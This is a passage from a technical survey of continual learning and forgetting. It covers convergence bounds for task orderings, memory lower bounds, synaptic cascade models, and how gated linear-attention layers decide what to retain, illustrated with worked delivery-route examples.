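They also cover tasks whose solution sets are convex but not flat. This includes linear classification, where a task's solutions are all the weight vectors that classify its examples correctly by at least a fixed margin. Training with very weak regularization then amounts to projecting onto this set. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues had proved a rate of k^(−1/4) for such tasks. Schliserman and Koren's bound is

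129 · (1 + ln k)²/k,

so here the rate is 1/k only up to a squared logarithm. The constants matter too. Forgetting on this scale can never exceed 1/2, and the bound falls below 1/2 only after about 34,000 visits. Whether the logarithms are necessary for general smooth losses is still an open question.

### Choosing the order

Expected forgetting also goes to zero under random ordering when each task appears only once. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues proved in 2025 that it does so at a rate of at least k^(−1/4) as the number of tasks, k, grows. The catastrophic forgetting in the sequence above therefore depends on task order, and shuffling the same tasks would prevent it. The rate has since improved to k^(−1/2), according to *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025). The proof of the 1/k rate does not directly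 cover tasks that appear only once, because it relies on independent draws.

Tsipory and colleagues study whether a learner can do better by choosing its next task. One greedy rule picks the task whose solution set is furthest from the current weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, this choice reduces the distance to w* the most. It also tends to put dissimilar tasks next to each other. In earlier experiments, dissimilar neighbors worked better than similar ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

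In Tsipory and colleagues' experiments, greedy task orders reduced the average loss faster than random ones, both on synthetic regression tasks and on image classification on top of a fixed, pretrained network. A simpler rule, which picks the task with the highest current error, did about as well, even when they estimated the errors from 1% of the data.

Greedy ordering does less well in the worst case, because choosing the task that looks best now can leave a poor order for the rest if each task is available only once. Tsipory and colleagues construct collections of tasks where a single greedy pass leaves the average loss above a fixed level, however many tasks there are. If the learner can repeat tasks, the loss falls at least as fast as k^(−1/3). They also propose mixing greedy and random choices, which did well in experiments and keeps the guarantees of random order.

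A greedy learner also needs some data from every remaining task before it can choose the next one. Engineers who can drive their car in only one country at a time may not have that data.

### Changing the weights less

Another way to reduce interference is to stop short of fitting each task exactly. Levinstein and colleagues add a penalty for changing the weights, so the learner minimizes

½‖Xₜw − yₜ‖² + ½cₜ‖w − wₜ₋₁‖².

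A larger cₜ keeps the new weights closer to the old ones. With a constant penalty of cₜ = ln k − 1, the expected error is at most 5 ln(k)/k. They get rid of the logarithm by increasing the penalty over time:

cₜ = (13/3) · (k + 1)/(k − t + 2).

This schedule gives an expected error of at most 20/(k + 1), which was the first proof of the optimal rate for random orders. The learner has to know in advance how many visits it will make. For a run of 100 visits, the penalty rises from 4.3 to 219. On a task with one example of length 1, the first visit corrects 19% of the error and the last corrects 0.5%. By the end, the learner barely learns new tasks, a failure that Chaudhry and colleagues call intransigence.

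Limiting the number of gradient steps per task has a similar effect, and Levinstein and colleagues prove the same rates for it. They also asked whether a learner could reach the optimal rate without a penalty, and the June 2026 proof shows that it can. With errors measured the same way, the bound for plain training is 1.5/(k + 1), less than a tenth of the bound for the increasing penalty. These bounds are guarantees, not measurements of actual performance, but the 1/k rate is no longer a reason to use a penalty when one solution fits every task.

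### When the assumptions fail

If tasks conflict, fitting each one exactly is a poor strategy. Suppose half of the delivery firm's tasks come from days when the bridge is open and trips take 20 minutes, and half from days when it is closed and they take 35. If the learner can't tell from the inputs which kind of day it is, it always forecasts the time from its latest task. Its average squared error over both kinds of day is 112.5, twice that of a constant forecast of 27.5 minutes, and more visits to the tasks don't reduce it.

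Moving only a fraction η of the way to each new answer helps, because the learner is again computing an exponential average. Its excess error is therefore η/(2 − η) times the variance of the answers. This doubles the unavoidable error at η = 1 but adds only about 1% at η = 0.02.

Schliserman and Koren prove a general version for random order and smooth convex losses. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess error is of order

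1/(ηk) + ησ²,

where σ² measures how strongly the tasks disagree at the best compromise. The second term does not shrink as k grows, unless the learner also reduces η. With a suitable η, the total is of order 1/k + σ/√k. A penalty on weight changes, which shortens each step, is therefore much easier to justify when tasks disagree.

Noisy labels can have the same effect, but a model with enough weights may fit the noise exactly. The assumption of a common solution then holds, but w* can become much longer, and all the bounds scale with its squared length. Suppose two inputs of length 1 are 1 degree apart, and both correct answers are close to 1. A weight vector of length 1 fits them. If noise raises the second answer to 1.1, the shortest vector that fits both has a squared length of 34, which makes the bounds 34 times looser.

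Levinstein and colleagues explain that much of the earlier theory of noisy labels restricts the inputs, usually by requiring either that features follow the same distribution in every task or that the tasks' covariance matrices commute, which means that they share the same principal directions. With commuting matrices, tasks no longer interfere through misaligned inputs, and noise is the only cause of forgetting. These results therefore don't show how noise and misalignment combine. The noiseless bounds cover only errors on the training examples, not on new ones.

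Extra weights can reduce forgetting when tasks are unrelated. If two one-example tasks have random inputs with d features, those inputs become closer to perpendicular as d grows. The formula for two tasks then gives average worst-case forgetting of (d − 1)/(2d(d + 2)), which is 0.06 for two features and 0.005 for 100. But extra weights don't help if the tasks' inputs stay at 45 degrees to each other. In 2024 Daniel Goldfarb and colleagues found that intermediate similarity caused the most forgetting in linear models with many more weights than examples. In models with barely enough weights to fit the data, more similar tasks always caused less forgetting.

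The theory applies to neural networks so wide that training hardly changes their internal features, because such networks behave like linear models. In ordinary networks, each task also changes the features that later tasks use, so no fixed set of projections describes training. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends the theory to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor.

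Evron, Levinstein and colleagues also warn that a method may get credit for an improvement that comes from the random task order used in many benchmarks. Timothée Lesort and colleagues found that when tasks came in random order, forgetting in neural networks declined as tasks accumulated, even with ordinary training. Real tasks often change gradually, which is closer to the order that causes catastrophic forgetting in the linear model.

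## How much can a learner of fixed size retain?

A learner that fits tasks in sequence and keeps only its current weights can forget almost everything if the tasks arrive in a bad order. It could forget less by storing information about each old task, but a real learner has a fixed amount of memory, and the number of tasks keeps growing. Fixed memory puts an information-theoretic limit on how much the learner can retain, whatever its update rule.

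Suppose a learner has seen N independent yes-or-no facts, each as likely to be true as false, and its entire memory consists of s bits. It must later answer a question about any of the facts. Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, proves that if the learner gets fact i wrong with probability vᵢ, then

[1 − H₂(v₁)] + [1 − H₂(v₂)] + … + [1 − H₂(v_N)] ≤ s.

Here H₂(v) = −v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits about an event of probability v. A fact the learner always gets right uses one bit of the budget, and a fact it guesses uses none. Andris Ambainis and colleagues published the original version of this bound in 1999.

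The proof compares the uncertainty about the facts before and after the learner consults its memory. Beforehand, the uncertainty is N bits. Once we know the learner's answer to question i, we are unsure only whether that answer is wrong, which leaves at most H₂(vᵢ) bits of uncertainty about fact i. The memory must therefore have supplied at least N − Σᵢ H₂(vᵢ) bits, and a memory of s bits can supply at most s.

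For example, the delivery firm has learned 50 door codes of 20 bits each, so N = 1,000, but it has room for only 100 bits.

| Method | Average accuracy per bit |
|---|---|
| Keep 100 bits exactly and guess the rest | 55% |
| Store the majority value of each group of ten bits | 62% |
| Upper limit for any method | 68% |

The limit comes from spreading the errors evenly, with a tenth of a bit of storage for each bit of code. Solving 1 − H₂(v) = 0.1 gives an error rate v of 0.316. Because H₂ is concave, dividing the errors unevenly cannot raise the average accuracy. Ambainis and colleagues also showed that a learner can come close to this limit with a little extra storage.

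The method with the highest average accuracy is not always the most useful. At 68% accuracy per bit, the firm would get a whole code right only about once in 2,000 attempts, if the errors are independent. If it instead keeps five codes exactly and discards the other 45, it can open five doors.

The same bound limits how much a learner can add to a full memory without forgetting. Suppose a 100-bit memory holds 100 facts perfectly, and the learner must then learn 50 new ones perfectly. The new facts take 50 bits, which leaves half a bit for each old fact, so the average error rate on the old facts must rise to at least 11%. But if the learner only has to answer questions about the latest fact, one bit is enough, however many facts it has seen.

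Wu stresses that the bound depends on the facts being independent. If a thousand trip times can be computed exactly from two coefficients, the learner only needs room for the coefficients. The s bits must also include everything the learner can consult later, such as saved files and stored random seeds.

### When memory must grow with the number of tasks

For some problems, a fixed amount of memory is enough for any number of tasks. In linear regression, a learner can keep the information matrix and the vector bₜ from recursive least squares run without forgetting. Together they determine, up to a constant, the total squared error of every weight vector on all past data. With 100 features, they contain 5,150 numbers, however many tasks the learner has seen. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that a well-chosen set of memory vectors can also recover this total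 exactly. The proof relies on the curvature of squared error being the same for all weights. In logistic regression, the curvature changes with the weights, so such a summary is only approximate.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, show that other problems have no compact summary. Their learner sees M classification tasks in turn and can draw as many examples as it wants from each. It must end up with one classifier whose error on every task is at most ε. The learner knows that some rule in a given set fits all the tasks perfectly. Let d be the VC dimension of that set and b the number of bits needed to describe one input. A learner that goes through the tasks once may then need a memory of order

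Mdb/ε bits.

With M = 100, d = 10, b = 50 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 5 million bits, ignoring constants. A single rule takes only about db = 500 bits to write down, but the learner can't just store one that fits the tasks so far, because many rules may fit them and it doesn't know which will also fit the next task. Learning one task takes roughly d/ε examples of b bits each, so the bound is about the size of M training sets. In the worst case, then, the learner can do little better than keep data from every task.

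If each test question came with the name of its task, the learner could store a separate rule for each task. This would take about Mdb bits in total, or 50,000 in the example.

The proof treats the learner's memory as a message passed between three people. In the simplest version, Alice has a secret number between 1 and B, and Bob has a list of B/2 other numbers. Charlie receives either Alice's number or a random number from Bob's list, with equal probability, and must say which. Alice can send one message to Bob, who can then send one to Charlie.

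If Alice reveals nothing, Bob can't tell her number from the others missing from his list, so his message must let Charlie check whether any given number is on the list. This amounts to storing about B yes-or-no facts. By the retention bound, doing so with two-thirds accuracy takes about 0.08B bits. A small hint from Alice makes the problem much easier. For example, the three could agree beforehand to divide the numbers into 100 random groups. Alice would name the group containing her number, and Charlie would check whether his number is in it.

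The full problem combines Md copies of this game, with B = Md. Alice has M tasks with d secret numbers each, and all her examples are labeled 1. Bob has one more task, whose examples are all labeled 0. His task contains a list for each of the d secrets in one of Alice's tasks, and Charlie must label a single number that belongs to one of those secrets. Alice doesn't know which secret will matter, so unless her message has on the order of Md bits, it reveals almost nothing about the relevant one, and Bob must send on the order of Md bits. If a continual learner could solve these tasks, Alice and Bob could send its memory after their respective tasks as their messages. The memory must therefore be on the order of Md bits at one of these two points.

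Charlie is essential to the argument. With only two people, Alice could use about db bits to send Bob one rule that fits her tasks, and Bob could correct it with his own data. Bob would get every answer right, but he would have to consult more data than the learner can store.

This simple version covers short inputs and a fixed error limit. For long inputs, hints such as the group number would keep Alice's message short even when B is very large. Chen and colleagues therefore replace her secret number with a line in a finite grid, because Charlie cannot recognize a line from a short hint.

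Repeated passes over the tasks can greatly reduce the memory requirement. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm based on boosting, which combines several classifiers and trains each with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. With c passes, it needs a memory of order

(M/ε)^(2/c) · db,

up to logarithmic factors. In the example, M/ε is 10,000. The factor multiplying db is 10,000 in the lower bound for one pass, but the algorithm reduces it to 100 with four passes and 10 with eight. The combined classifier usually lies outside the original set of rules. If the learner had to choose a rule from that set, the worst-case requirement could fall no faster than about 1/c³.

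The one-pass lower bound means that for any M, d and ε, and any large enough b, some set of rules requires this much memory. It does not show that pedestrian detection requires it. In linear regression, a learner can avoid the growth entirely by storing the right summary. A learner that stores only its weights can still drive forgetting to zero when compatible linear tasks repeat in random order.

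### Finding weights that fit every task

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) study learners that never forget. For each task, they consider the set of weights that pass some test, such as keeping every error below a limit. The learner's weights must always lie in the intersection of the sets for all tasks so far. Finding such weights is at least as hard as deciding whether the intersection is empty. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that the problem is NP-hard if the sets can be arbitrary polytopes (shapes with flat sides) or tropical hypersurfaces (certain surfaces made of flat pieces). No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

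Their main example, a linear model whose errors must all stay below a limit, does not support the conclusion. Each training example gives two linear inequalities, and a learner that stores them can use linear programming to find weights that satisfy them all in polynomial time. The problem is even easier when the fits are exact. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) describes each task's solutions in linear regression as an affine subspace, such as a line or a plane, and ordinary linear algebra finds where these subspaces meet.

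The hardness claim is more convincing for neural networks. But Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that fitting a single dataset can be NP-hard for a network with three units, so the difficulty doesn't come only from learning tasks in sequence.

In a second theorem, Knoblauch and colleagues show that a learner generally needs "perfect memory" to never forget. They treat two weight vectors as equivalent if both would pass the tests for exactly the same tasks, out of all possible tasks. Perfect memory means that the learner can reconstruct at least one vector from every group of equivalent vectors that passes all the earlier tests. The learner needs this because only one group might pass the next test, and the learner must know whether that group also passes the earlier ones.

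This argument depends on the learner having to detect conflicts between tasks. If the learner knew that some weight vector fit every task, and only one vector fit the new task, it could adopt that vector without remembering anything. The lower bound of Chen and colleagues is stronger in this respect because it holds even when the learner knows that a common solution exists.

Knoblauch and colleagues use their theorem to explain why methods that store or regenerate old examples had been more reliable in experiments than methods that penalize weight changes. The theorem is consistent with that pattern, but it applies to perfect retention and can't be used to compare methods that forget a little.

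### What to store about an old task

*A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) notes that learners with limited memory typically keep either a subset of the old data or summary statistics. More detailed summaries can prevent more forgetting, but they take up more memory.

Suppose the firm's old routes taught it one coefficient for distance and one for stops. Both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because longer trips had more stops. A new task requires the distance coefficient to rise by 1 and provides no information about stops. If the learner changes the two coefficients by u and v, the average squared error on the old routes rises by

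u² + v² + 1.8uv.

When u = 1, the learner can offset most of the damage by lowering the stop coefficient, but only if it has stored the relation between the features. The table shows the result when the learner makes the change that is smallest, judged by the information it has.

| Stored in addition to the old coefficients | Extra numbers for d features | Change in stop coefficient | Rise in old squared error |
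|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Importance of each coefficient separately | d | 0 | 1.00 |
| The single most important direction | d | −1 | 0.20 |
| The full information matrix | d(d + 1)/2 | −0.9 | 0.19 |

The second row corresponds to elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to each weight according to its estimated importance for old tasks. This method works better when features are uncorrelated. In this example, storing one direction instead takes the same space and brings the error close to the minimum. With 1,000 features, the full matrix contains 500,500 numbers, while ten directions take 10,000. The number of directions worth storing depends on how quickly their importance falls off.

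### How long memories last in simple synapses

Neuroscientists face a similar problem in explaining how the brain stores new memories in synapses, the connections between neurons, without erasing old ones. In many models from the 1980s, a network's capacity grew in proportion to its number of synapses. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, recounts how a project to build such a network on a chip found that new memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store practically nothing. The flaw was that the models let synapses grow stronger without limit, which is impossible in a physical device.

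Suppose each of N synapses is either weak or strong. A new memory assigns one of these states to each synapse at random, and each synapse adopts it with probability p. After t more memories, the probability that none of them has overwritten a given synapse is (1 − p)ᵗ. The signal from the original memory is therefore proportional to Np(1 − p)ᵗ, while the noise from all the other memories is proportional to √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is about

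√N · p · (1 − p)ᵗ ≈ √N · p · e^(−pt).

This is exponential forgetting with λ = 1 − p. If a memory becomes unreadable when the ratio falls below 1, its lifetime is ln(p√N)/p memories. This matches the formula in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024). For a million synapses, the lifetimes are as follows.

| Update probability p | Initial signal-to-noise ratio | Lifetime in memories |
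|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 230 |
| 0.0027 | 2.7 | 368 |

The approximation e^(−pt) is accurate only for small p, and the exact expression gives a lifetime of 9 instead of 12 in the first row. The last row has the longest possible lifetime, √N/e, but its memories are barely readable even when new. A higher initial ratio lets a network recognize a memory from an incomplete or distorted cue.

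Adding synapses helps little. At p = 0.5, a hundred times as many would extend the lifetime by fewer than five memories. Fusi adds that synapses with m levels of strength can increase capacity by a factor of at most m², and that capacity still grows only with the logarithm of N.

### Hidden states at several timescales

A mixture of fast and slow synapses can combine a strong initial signal with a long lifetime. Suppose we divide the million synapses into ten equal groups with p = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/512. After t memories, the groups with p much larger than 1/t have lost the original memory, and those with p much smaller than 1/t stored it only weakly. Most of the remaining signal comes from groups with p near 1/t, so the total declines roughly as 1/t until the signal in even the slowest group starts to fade. The initial signal-to-noise ratio is 200 and the lifetime is about 120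 memories. A memory starts 20 times as strong as it would with p = 0.01 for every synapse, but lasts about half as long.

The cascade model, which Fusi, Drew and Abbott published in 2005, gives every synapse this range of speeds. Each synapse is still weak or strong, but it also has a hidden level. A synapse at the top level changes easily, and the probability of change halves with each level below. If a new memory assigns the state that a synapse already has, the synapse may move down a level. If a memory switches the synapse's state, the synapse returns to the top. Consistent experience therefore makes a synapse harder to change. The signal again decays as 1/t, but Fusi reports that it is considerably stronger than in a population of separate fast and slow synapses.

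Power-law forgetting in a cascade model does not depend on synapses returning to the top level when they switch between weak and strong. *Power-law forgetting in synapses with metaplasticity* (Mehta and Luck, 2011) compared an extended cascade model with a version in which a synapse can switch while staying at the same depth. The two versions responded differently just after a long, consistent signal, but their long-run forgetting followed the same power law.

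The bidirectional cascade model, which Marcus Benna and Fusi published in 2016, gives each synapse a chain of interacting variables. The first is the strength of the connection. Each of the others moves towards a weighted average of its neighbors, and those further along the chain move more slowly. A change in strength gradually spreads down the chain, and the chain later pulls the strength back towards its earlier value. Heat applied to one end of a long metal rod spreads in much the same way. After time t it has covered a length proportional to √t, so the temperature at the heated end falls as 1/√t.

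Decay by a power law slower than 1/√t would make synaptic strengths grow too quickly. The strength of a synapse is the sum of the traces left by all past memories. If these traces are independent and shrink as 1/√t, their squares shrink as 1/t, so the variance of the sum is only about ln N after N memories. With a slower power law, the variance would grow as a power of N.

The decay rates largely determine the lifetimes. A ratio of √N/t falls to 1 after √N memories, while √(N/t) falls to 1 only after N. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (Fusi, 2017) gives more precise formulas with logarithmic factors. The last two columns below apply these formulas without constants, so they show only orders of magnitude. The larger N is Fusi's figure for the human brain.

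| Model | Decay | Initial signal-to-noise ratio | Lifetime | N = 1 million | N = 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast two-state | e^(−pt) | √N | ln N | 14 | 35 |
| Slow two-state | e^(−pt) | constant | √N | 1,000 | 32 million |
| Cascade | 1/t | √N/ln N | √N/ln N | 72 | 920,000 |
| Bidirectional cascade | 1/√t | √(N/ln N) | N/ln N | 72,000 | 29 trillion |

These gains require more complex synapses. Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli proved in 2013 that in a network of N synapses with S internal states each, no memory can last longer than order S√N. Memories in the bidirectional model can last a long time because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the chain.

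All these lifetimes hold for an ideal observer who can read every synapse directly, and for random, unrelated memories that strengthen and weaken synapses equally often. Real experiences resemble one another, which can help a learner that stores only what is new in each one. Fusi also describes how sparse memories last longer. If a memory activates a tenth of the neurons and changes only the connections between them, it affects 1% of the synapses, so forgetting takes about 100 times as many memories, but each memory contains less information.

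A network can also forget much faster when related experiences arrive in blocks, even if it has room for all of them, as in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment with rotated digits. Zenke and Laborieux suggest that the cascade model had limited success in deep networks partly because real weight updates are unbalanced and related to one another.

### When discarding is the best choice

A limit on storage does not tell a learner what to discard. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) judges this by the effect on future predictions. Let Hₜ be everything the learner has observed up to step t, Uₜ what it has retained, and Yₜ₊₁ the next outcome. Even if the learner makes perfect use of Uₜ, its prediction is usually worse than one based on the full history. The expected gap, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

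I(Yₜ₊₁; Hₜ | Uₜ),

the information about the next outcome that is in the history but missing from the learner's state. This gap divides exactly into two kinds of loss, summed over all past updates:

- Forgetting is useful information that was in the learner's previous state and that the update discarded.
- Implasticity is useful information in the new observation that the update failed to absorb.

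Neither includes information that later observations repeat before the prediction. This measure therefore does not count forgetting a task that never returns as a loss, even if accuracy on that task falls to chance.

Suppose the delivery firm can store only one bit. It knows whether the bridge is open and is now told whether the tunnel is open. Each is open with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The next trip uses the bridge with probability r and the tunnel otherwise, and the firm must predict whether the route will be open. If it keeps the bridge's status, its expected loss is 1 − r bits, all from implasticity. If it stores the tunnel's status instead, its expected loss is r bits, all from forgetting. It should replace the old information when r is below 1/2, even though that information is still correct.

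The threshold changes if the old information may be out of date. If it has a 90% chance of still being right, it is worth 1 − H₂(0.1) = 0.53 bits when the trip uses the bridge. The firm should then replace it unless r is above 0.65. If a driver will report on the bridge before the next trip, the firm loses nothing by forgetting the old information.

A learner with less memory does not always need to forget faster. The 2023 paper also considers a learner that tracks a fluctuating quantity with a constant step size but must round its estimate after each update. With unlimited precision, the loss from forgetting would be zero at any step size below 1, because the learner could work out its previous estimate from the new one and the latest observation. Rounding destroys some of this information, but the paper proves that for a fixed information capacity, the best step size is the same as with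 unlimited precision.

The proof treats rounding as random noise. If the capacity is C nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the noise makes up a share e^(−2C) of the estimate's variance at every step size. The estimate therefore explains 1 − e^(−2C) times as much of the target's variation as it would without rounding, which is 98% as much for two nats and 63% for half a nat. Because this factor does not depend on the step size, the best step size is the same at every capacity. This would not hold if the amount of rounding noise were fixed instead of the capacity, because a larger step would then make the noise a smaller share of the estimate's variance.

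A learner with limited capacity may also need to keep learning in a world that never changes. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) argues that if an environment appears to be changing to every agent of a given size, an agent of that size that stops learning will lose accuracy through implasticity. For example, a driver who can remember the streets of only one district must learn new ones after moving to another, even though the streets in both districts stay the same. What the driver remembers about the old district is still correct, but replacing it is the best use of the driver's memory if most future trips are in the new district.

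## How do sequence models decide what to keep in a fixed-size memory?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it needs information from earlier in the text. Linear-attention layers and the closely related state-space layers compress everything read so far into a matrix of fixed size, which they update at each token. Reading with these layers is therefore a form of online learning, and the matrix, like any fixed-size memory, can hold only a limited number of bits.

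Each token supplies a key vector, which acts as a label, and a value vector, which holds the content to store under that label. To retrieve a value, the layer multiplies the matrix by a third vector, the query, which should resemble that value's key.

Ordinary training determines how the model computes keys, values and queries. The matrix starts empty for each new text and changes as the model reads. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) treats these changes as a regression problem, where the goal is to find a matrix M such that M times each key is close to the matching value.

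### Three updates on two overlapping keys

Suppose a text gives 20 minutes for the bridge route and then 35 minutes for the tunnel route. The key for the bridge is (1, 0) and the key for the tunnel is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their inner product, which measures their overlap, is 0.6. Each value is a single number, so M is a row of two numbers.

Plain linear attention adds up the products of values and keys:

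Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ.

After both sentences, M = 20 · (1, 0) + 35 · (0.6, 0.8) = (41, 28). A query for the bridge returns 41, which is the correct 20 plus 21 (0.6 · 35) of interference from the tunnel. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026) note in *Streaming Recurrent Memory* that this interference is small only when keys are nearly perpendicular.

A decay gate multiplies the old matrix by a forgetting factor before adding the new pair:

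Mₜ = λₜMₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ.

With λ = 0.9, M becomes (39, 28). The bridge's contribution shrinks from 20 to 18, which slightly reduces its interference with the tunnel.

The delta rule first looks up what the matrix already returns for the new key and then corrects that answer:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Mₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ.

Here βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. After the first sentence, M = (20, 0) and a query for the tunnel returns 12. With βₜ = 1, the layer corrects the full error of 23, so M becomes (33.8, 18.4) and the tunnel query returns exactly 35.

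A later sentence in the text raises the bridge time to 30 minutes because of roadworks. The table shows what each method returns before and after that sentence, with the correct answers in the headings.

| Method | Bridge (20) | Tunnel (35) | Bridge after roadworks (30) | Tunnel after roadworks (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accumulation | 41 | 47 | 71 | 65 |
| Decay gate, λ = 0.9 | 39 | 45.8 | 65.1 | 59.2 |
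| Delta rule, β = 1 | 33.8 | 35 | 30 | 32.7 |
| Weighted least squares, λ = 0.9 | 20 | 35 | 25.5 | 35 |

The first two methods add the new bridge time to the old one, and least squares averages them. Only the delta rule replaces the old time, but each correction also disturbs the answer for the other route. Wang, Shi and Fox show that the rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error for the latest pair. With β = 1 and keys of length 1, this step is the same projection as in linear regression on a sequence of tasks, so overlapping keys interfere as overlapping tasks do.

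### The gate as regression and as a penalty

The last row of the table comes from the regression problem that a constant gate approximates. This is recursive least squares with a forgetting factor, with keys as inputs and values as outcomes. Its solution is

Mₜ = (Σ λᵗ⁻ⁱvᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σ λᵗ⁻ⁱkᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹,

where the second bracket is the information matrix. Inverting that matrix at every token is slow on current hardware. If the layer replaces it with the identity matrix, only the first sum remains, and that sum follows the gated update exactly. Wang, Shi and Fox call this a crude approximation, because it ignores how the keys overlap. Without a gate, it gives the best linear memory only if all the keys are perpendicular and have length 1.

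Dropping the inverse also changes what the layer forgets. Suppose the next 100 tokens have keys perpendicular to the bridge's, and λ = 0.99. Recursive least squares would still return 20 minutes for the bridge, although that estimate would rest on less evidence. The gated layer would return 7.3 minutes, because its gate shrinks the stored content.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, derive the gate from a penalty instead. In their framework, called MIRAS, the layer chooses the M that minimizes

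−2vₜᵀMkₜ + ‖M − λMₜ₋₁‖².

The first term rewards agreement with the new value, and the second penalizes distance from a shrunken copy of the old matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives the gated update. The shrinking step is also equivalent to a ridge penalty on the size of M, as Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *SDG*. If an entry of the old matrix is m, then λm is the x that minimizes

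½(x − m)² + ½(1/λ − 1)x².

A gate of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.11, and a gate of 1 to no penalty.

Other penalties produce other kinds of forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues propose one that multiplies each entry by λ and then moves it a fixed amount towards zero, or sets it to zero if it is already within that amount of zero. With λ = 0.9 and an amount of 1, an entry of 20 becomes 17 and an entry of 1 becomes 0. Their new models outperformed earlier recurrent models and transformers on language modeling and commonsense tests. These models also replace the matrix with a small neural network, so the results do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

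Behrouz and colleagues prefer the name "retention gate", arguing that the model doesn't erase anything but may fail to retain it, much as people lose access to memories that still exist. The analogy is weak for the gated matrix, because nothing from the earlier text remains in the matrix when λ is zero.

### Gates that depend on the text

A stored item's weight is the product of all the gates since the model stored it. With a constant gate, this weight depends only on the item's age. Most newer models compute the gate λₜ from the current token, so the weight also depends on which tokens followed the item. For example, if the gate is 0.999 for ordinary tokens and 0.1 at the start of a new document, an item keeps about 90% of its weight after 100 tokens of the same document, but only about 9% if a new document began in between.

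A layer usually has several heads, each with its own matrix. Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with decay, uses one gate per head. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate gate for each key channel (a column of the matrix), so one head can forget some channels quickly and others slowly.

Deng and colleagues point out that in both designs, the gate does not depend on the contents of the matrix it decays. This lets the hardware compute many gates in parallel, but the same token representation produces the same gate whether the matrix is almost empty or full of useful information. They add a second gate after every 64 tokens, based on how each entry of the matrix has changed over those tokens. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, this improved language modeling and average retrieval for all four architectures they tried, but results on reasoning and long texts were mixed.

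Training must also teach the model what to store before it is clear what later text will require. Most models learn this by tracing later errors back through the whole passage. Elsayed and colleagues study a learner that keeps no past inputs and can trace errors back only one step, so it gets no feedback on what it stored earlier. They therefore fix the rule for computing keys and values and train only the queries and the decay.

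### Enough room, too little retention

A model may fail to recall something because its matrix is too small or because it has not learned to retain it. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) separates these explanations with a copying task. A single-layer model reads 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 and must then reproduce them in order. During reproduction, the model receives the correct preceding tokens at each step and its matrix stays frozen, so decay acts only while the model reads. Each of the six models has eight heads with one 128 × 128 matrix per head, or 131,072 entries in total.

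Lindqvist and Orvieto calculated each gate's half-life from its average decay. They then set all decay factors in the trained models to 1, without retraining, and repeated the test.

| Model | Gates | Channels with a half-life below one token | Accuracy with learned decay | Accuracy with decay fixed to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | None | – | 91.4% | – |
| DeltaNet (delta rule) | None | – | 90.4% | – |
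| Gated DeltaNet | One per head | 0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Gated linear attention | One per head | 0% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Gated linear attention | One per channel | 30.7% | 66.8% | 58.4% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One per channel | 43.7% | 48.5% | 0.4% |

Every token matters equally in this task, so the best gate is close to 1, and the models with one gate per head learned values close to that. Gated DeltaNet's half-lives exceeded a billion tokens and gated linear attention's were mostly around 200,000, so fixing the decay to 1 changed almost nothing.

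In the models with a gate per channel, the channels split into two groups. Most had half-lives of tens of thousands of tokens or more, but a large minority erased nearly everything at each step. Since capacity grows roughly in proportion to the size of the matrix, losing 30.7% of the channels should reduce linear attention's accuracy from 91.4% to about 63%, and losing 43.7% should reduce DeltaNet's from 90.4% to about 51%. The measured accuracies, 66.8% and 48.5%, are close to these estimates.

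These models had as much memory as the others, and their gates could have been near 1 in every channel, but training did not produce those settings. Turning off the decay afterwards doesn't fix them, because their other weights had adapted to channels that were constantly cleared. The drop to 0.4% therefore does not show that Kimi Delta Attention needs decay to copy. The gate results come from a single training run per model, so the exact shares could vary.

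The memory was also far from its limit in bits. Linear attention's 91.4% accuracy requires roughly 54,000 bits of information about the tokens, or 0.4 bits per matrix entry, while computers typically use 16 or 32 bits to store each entry. Overlap between keys is a more immediate constraint, because a head with 128 key channels can have at most 128 perpendicular keys.

Ordinary language training leaves even more capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, then tested how well they could repeat a passage of 2,048 tokens. A DeltaNet model predicted 56% of the tokens correctly, compared with 95.4% for a transformer with softmax attention, the standard kind. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy was around 50%, about the same as when it had never seen the passage. After further training on copying, it reached 99.8% with a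 matrix of the same size, but its accuracy on text without an earlier copy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

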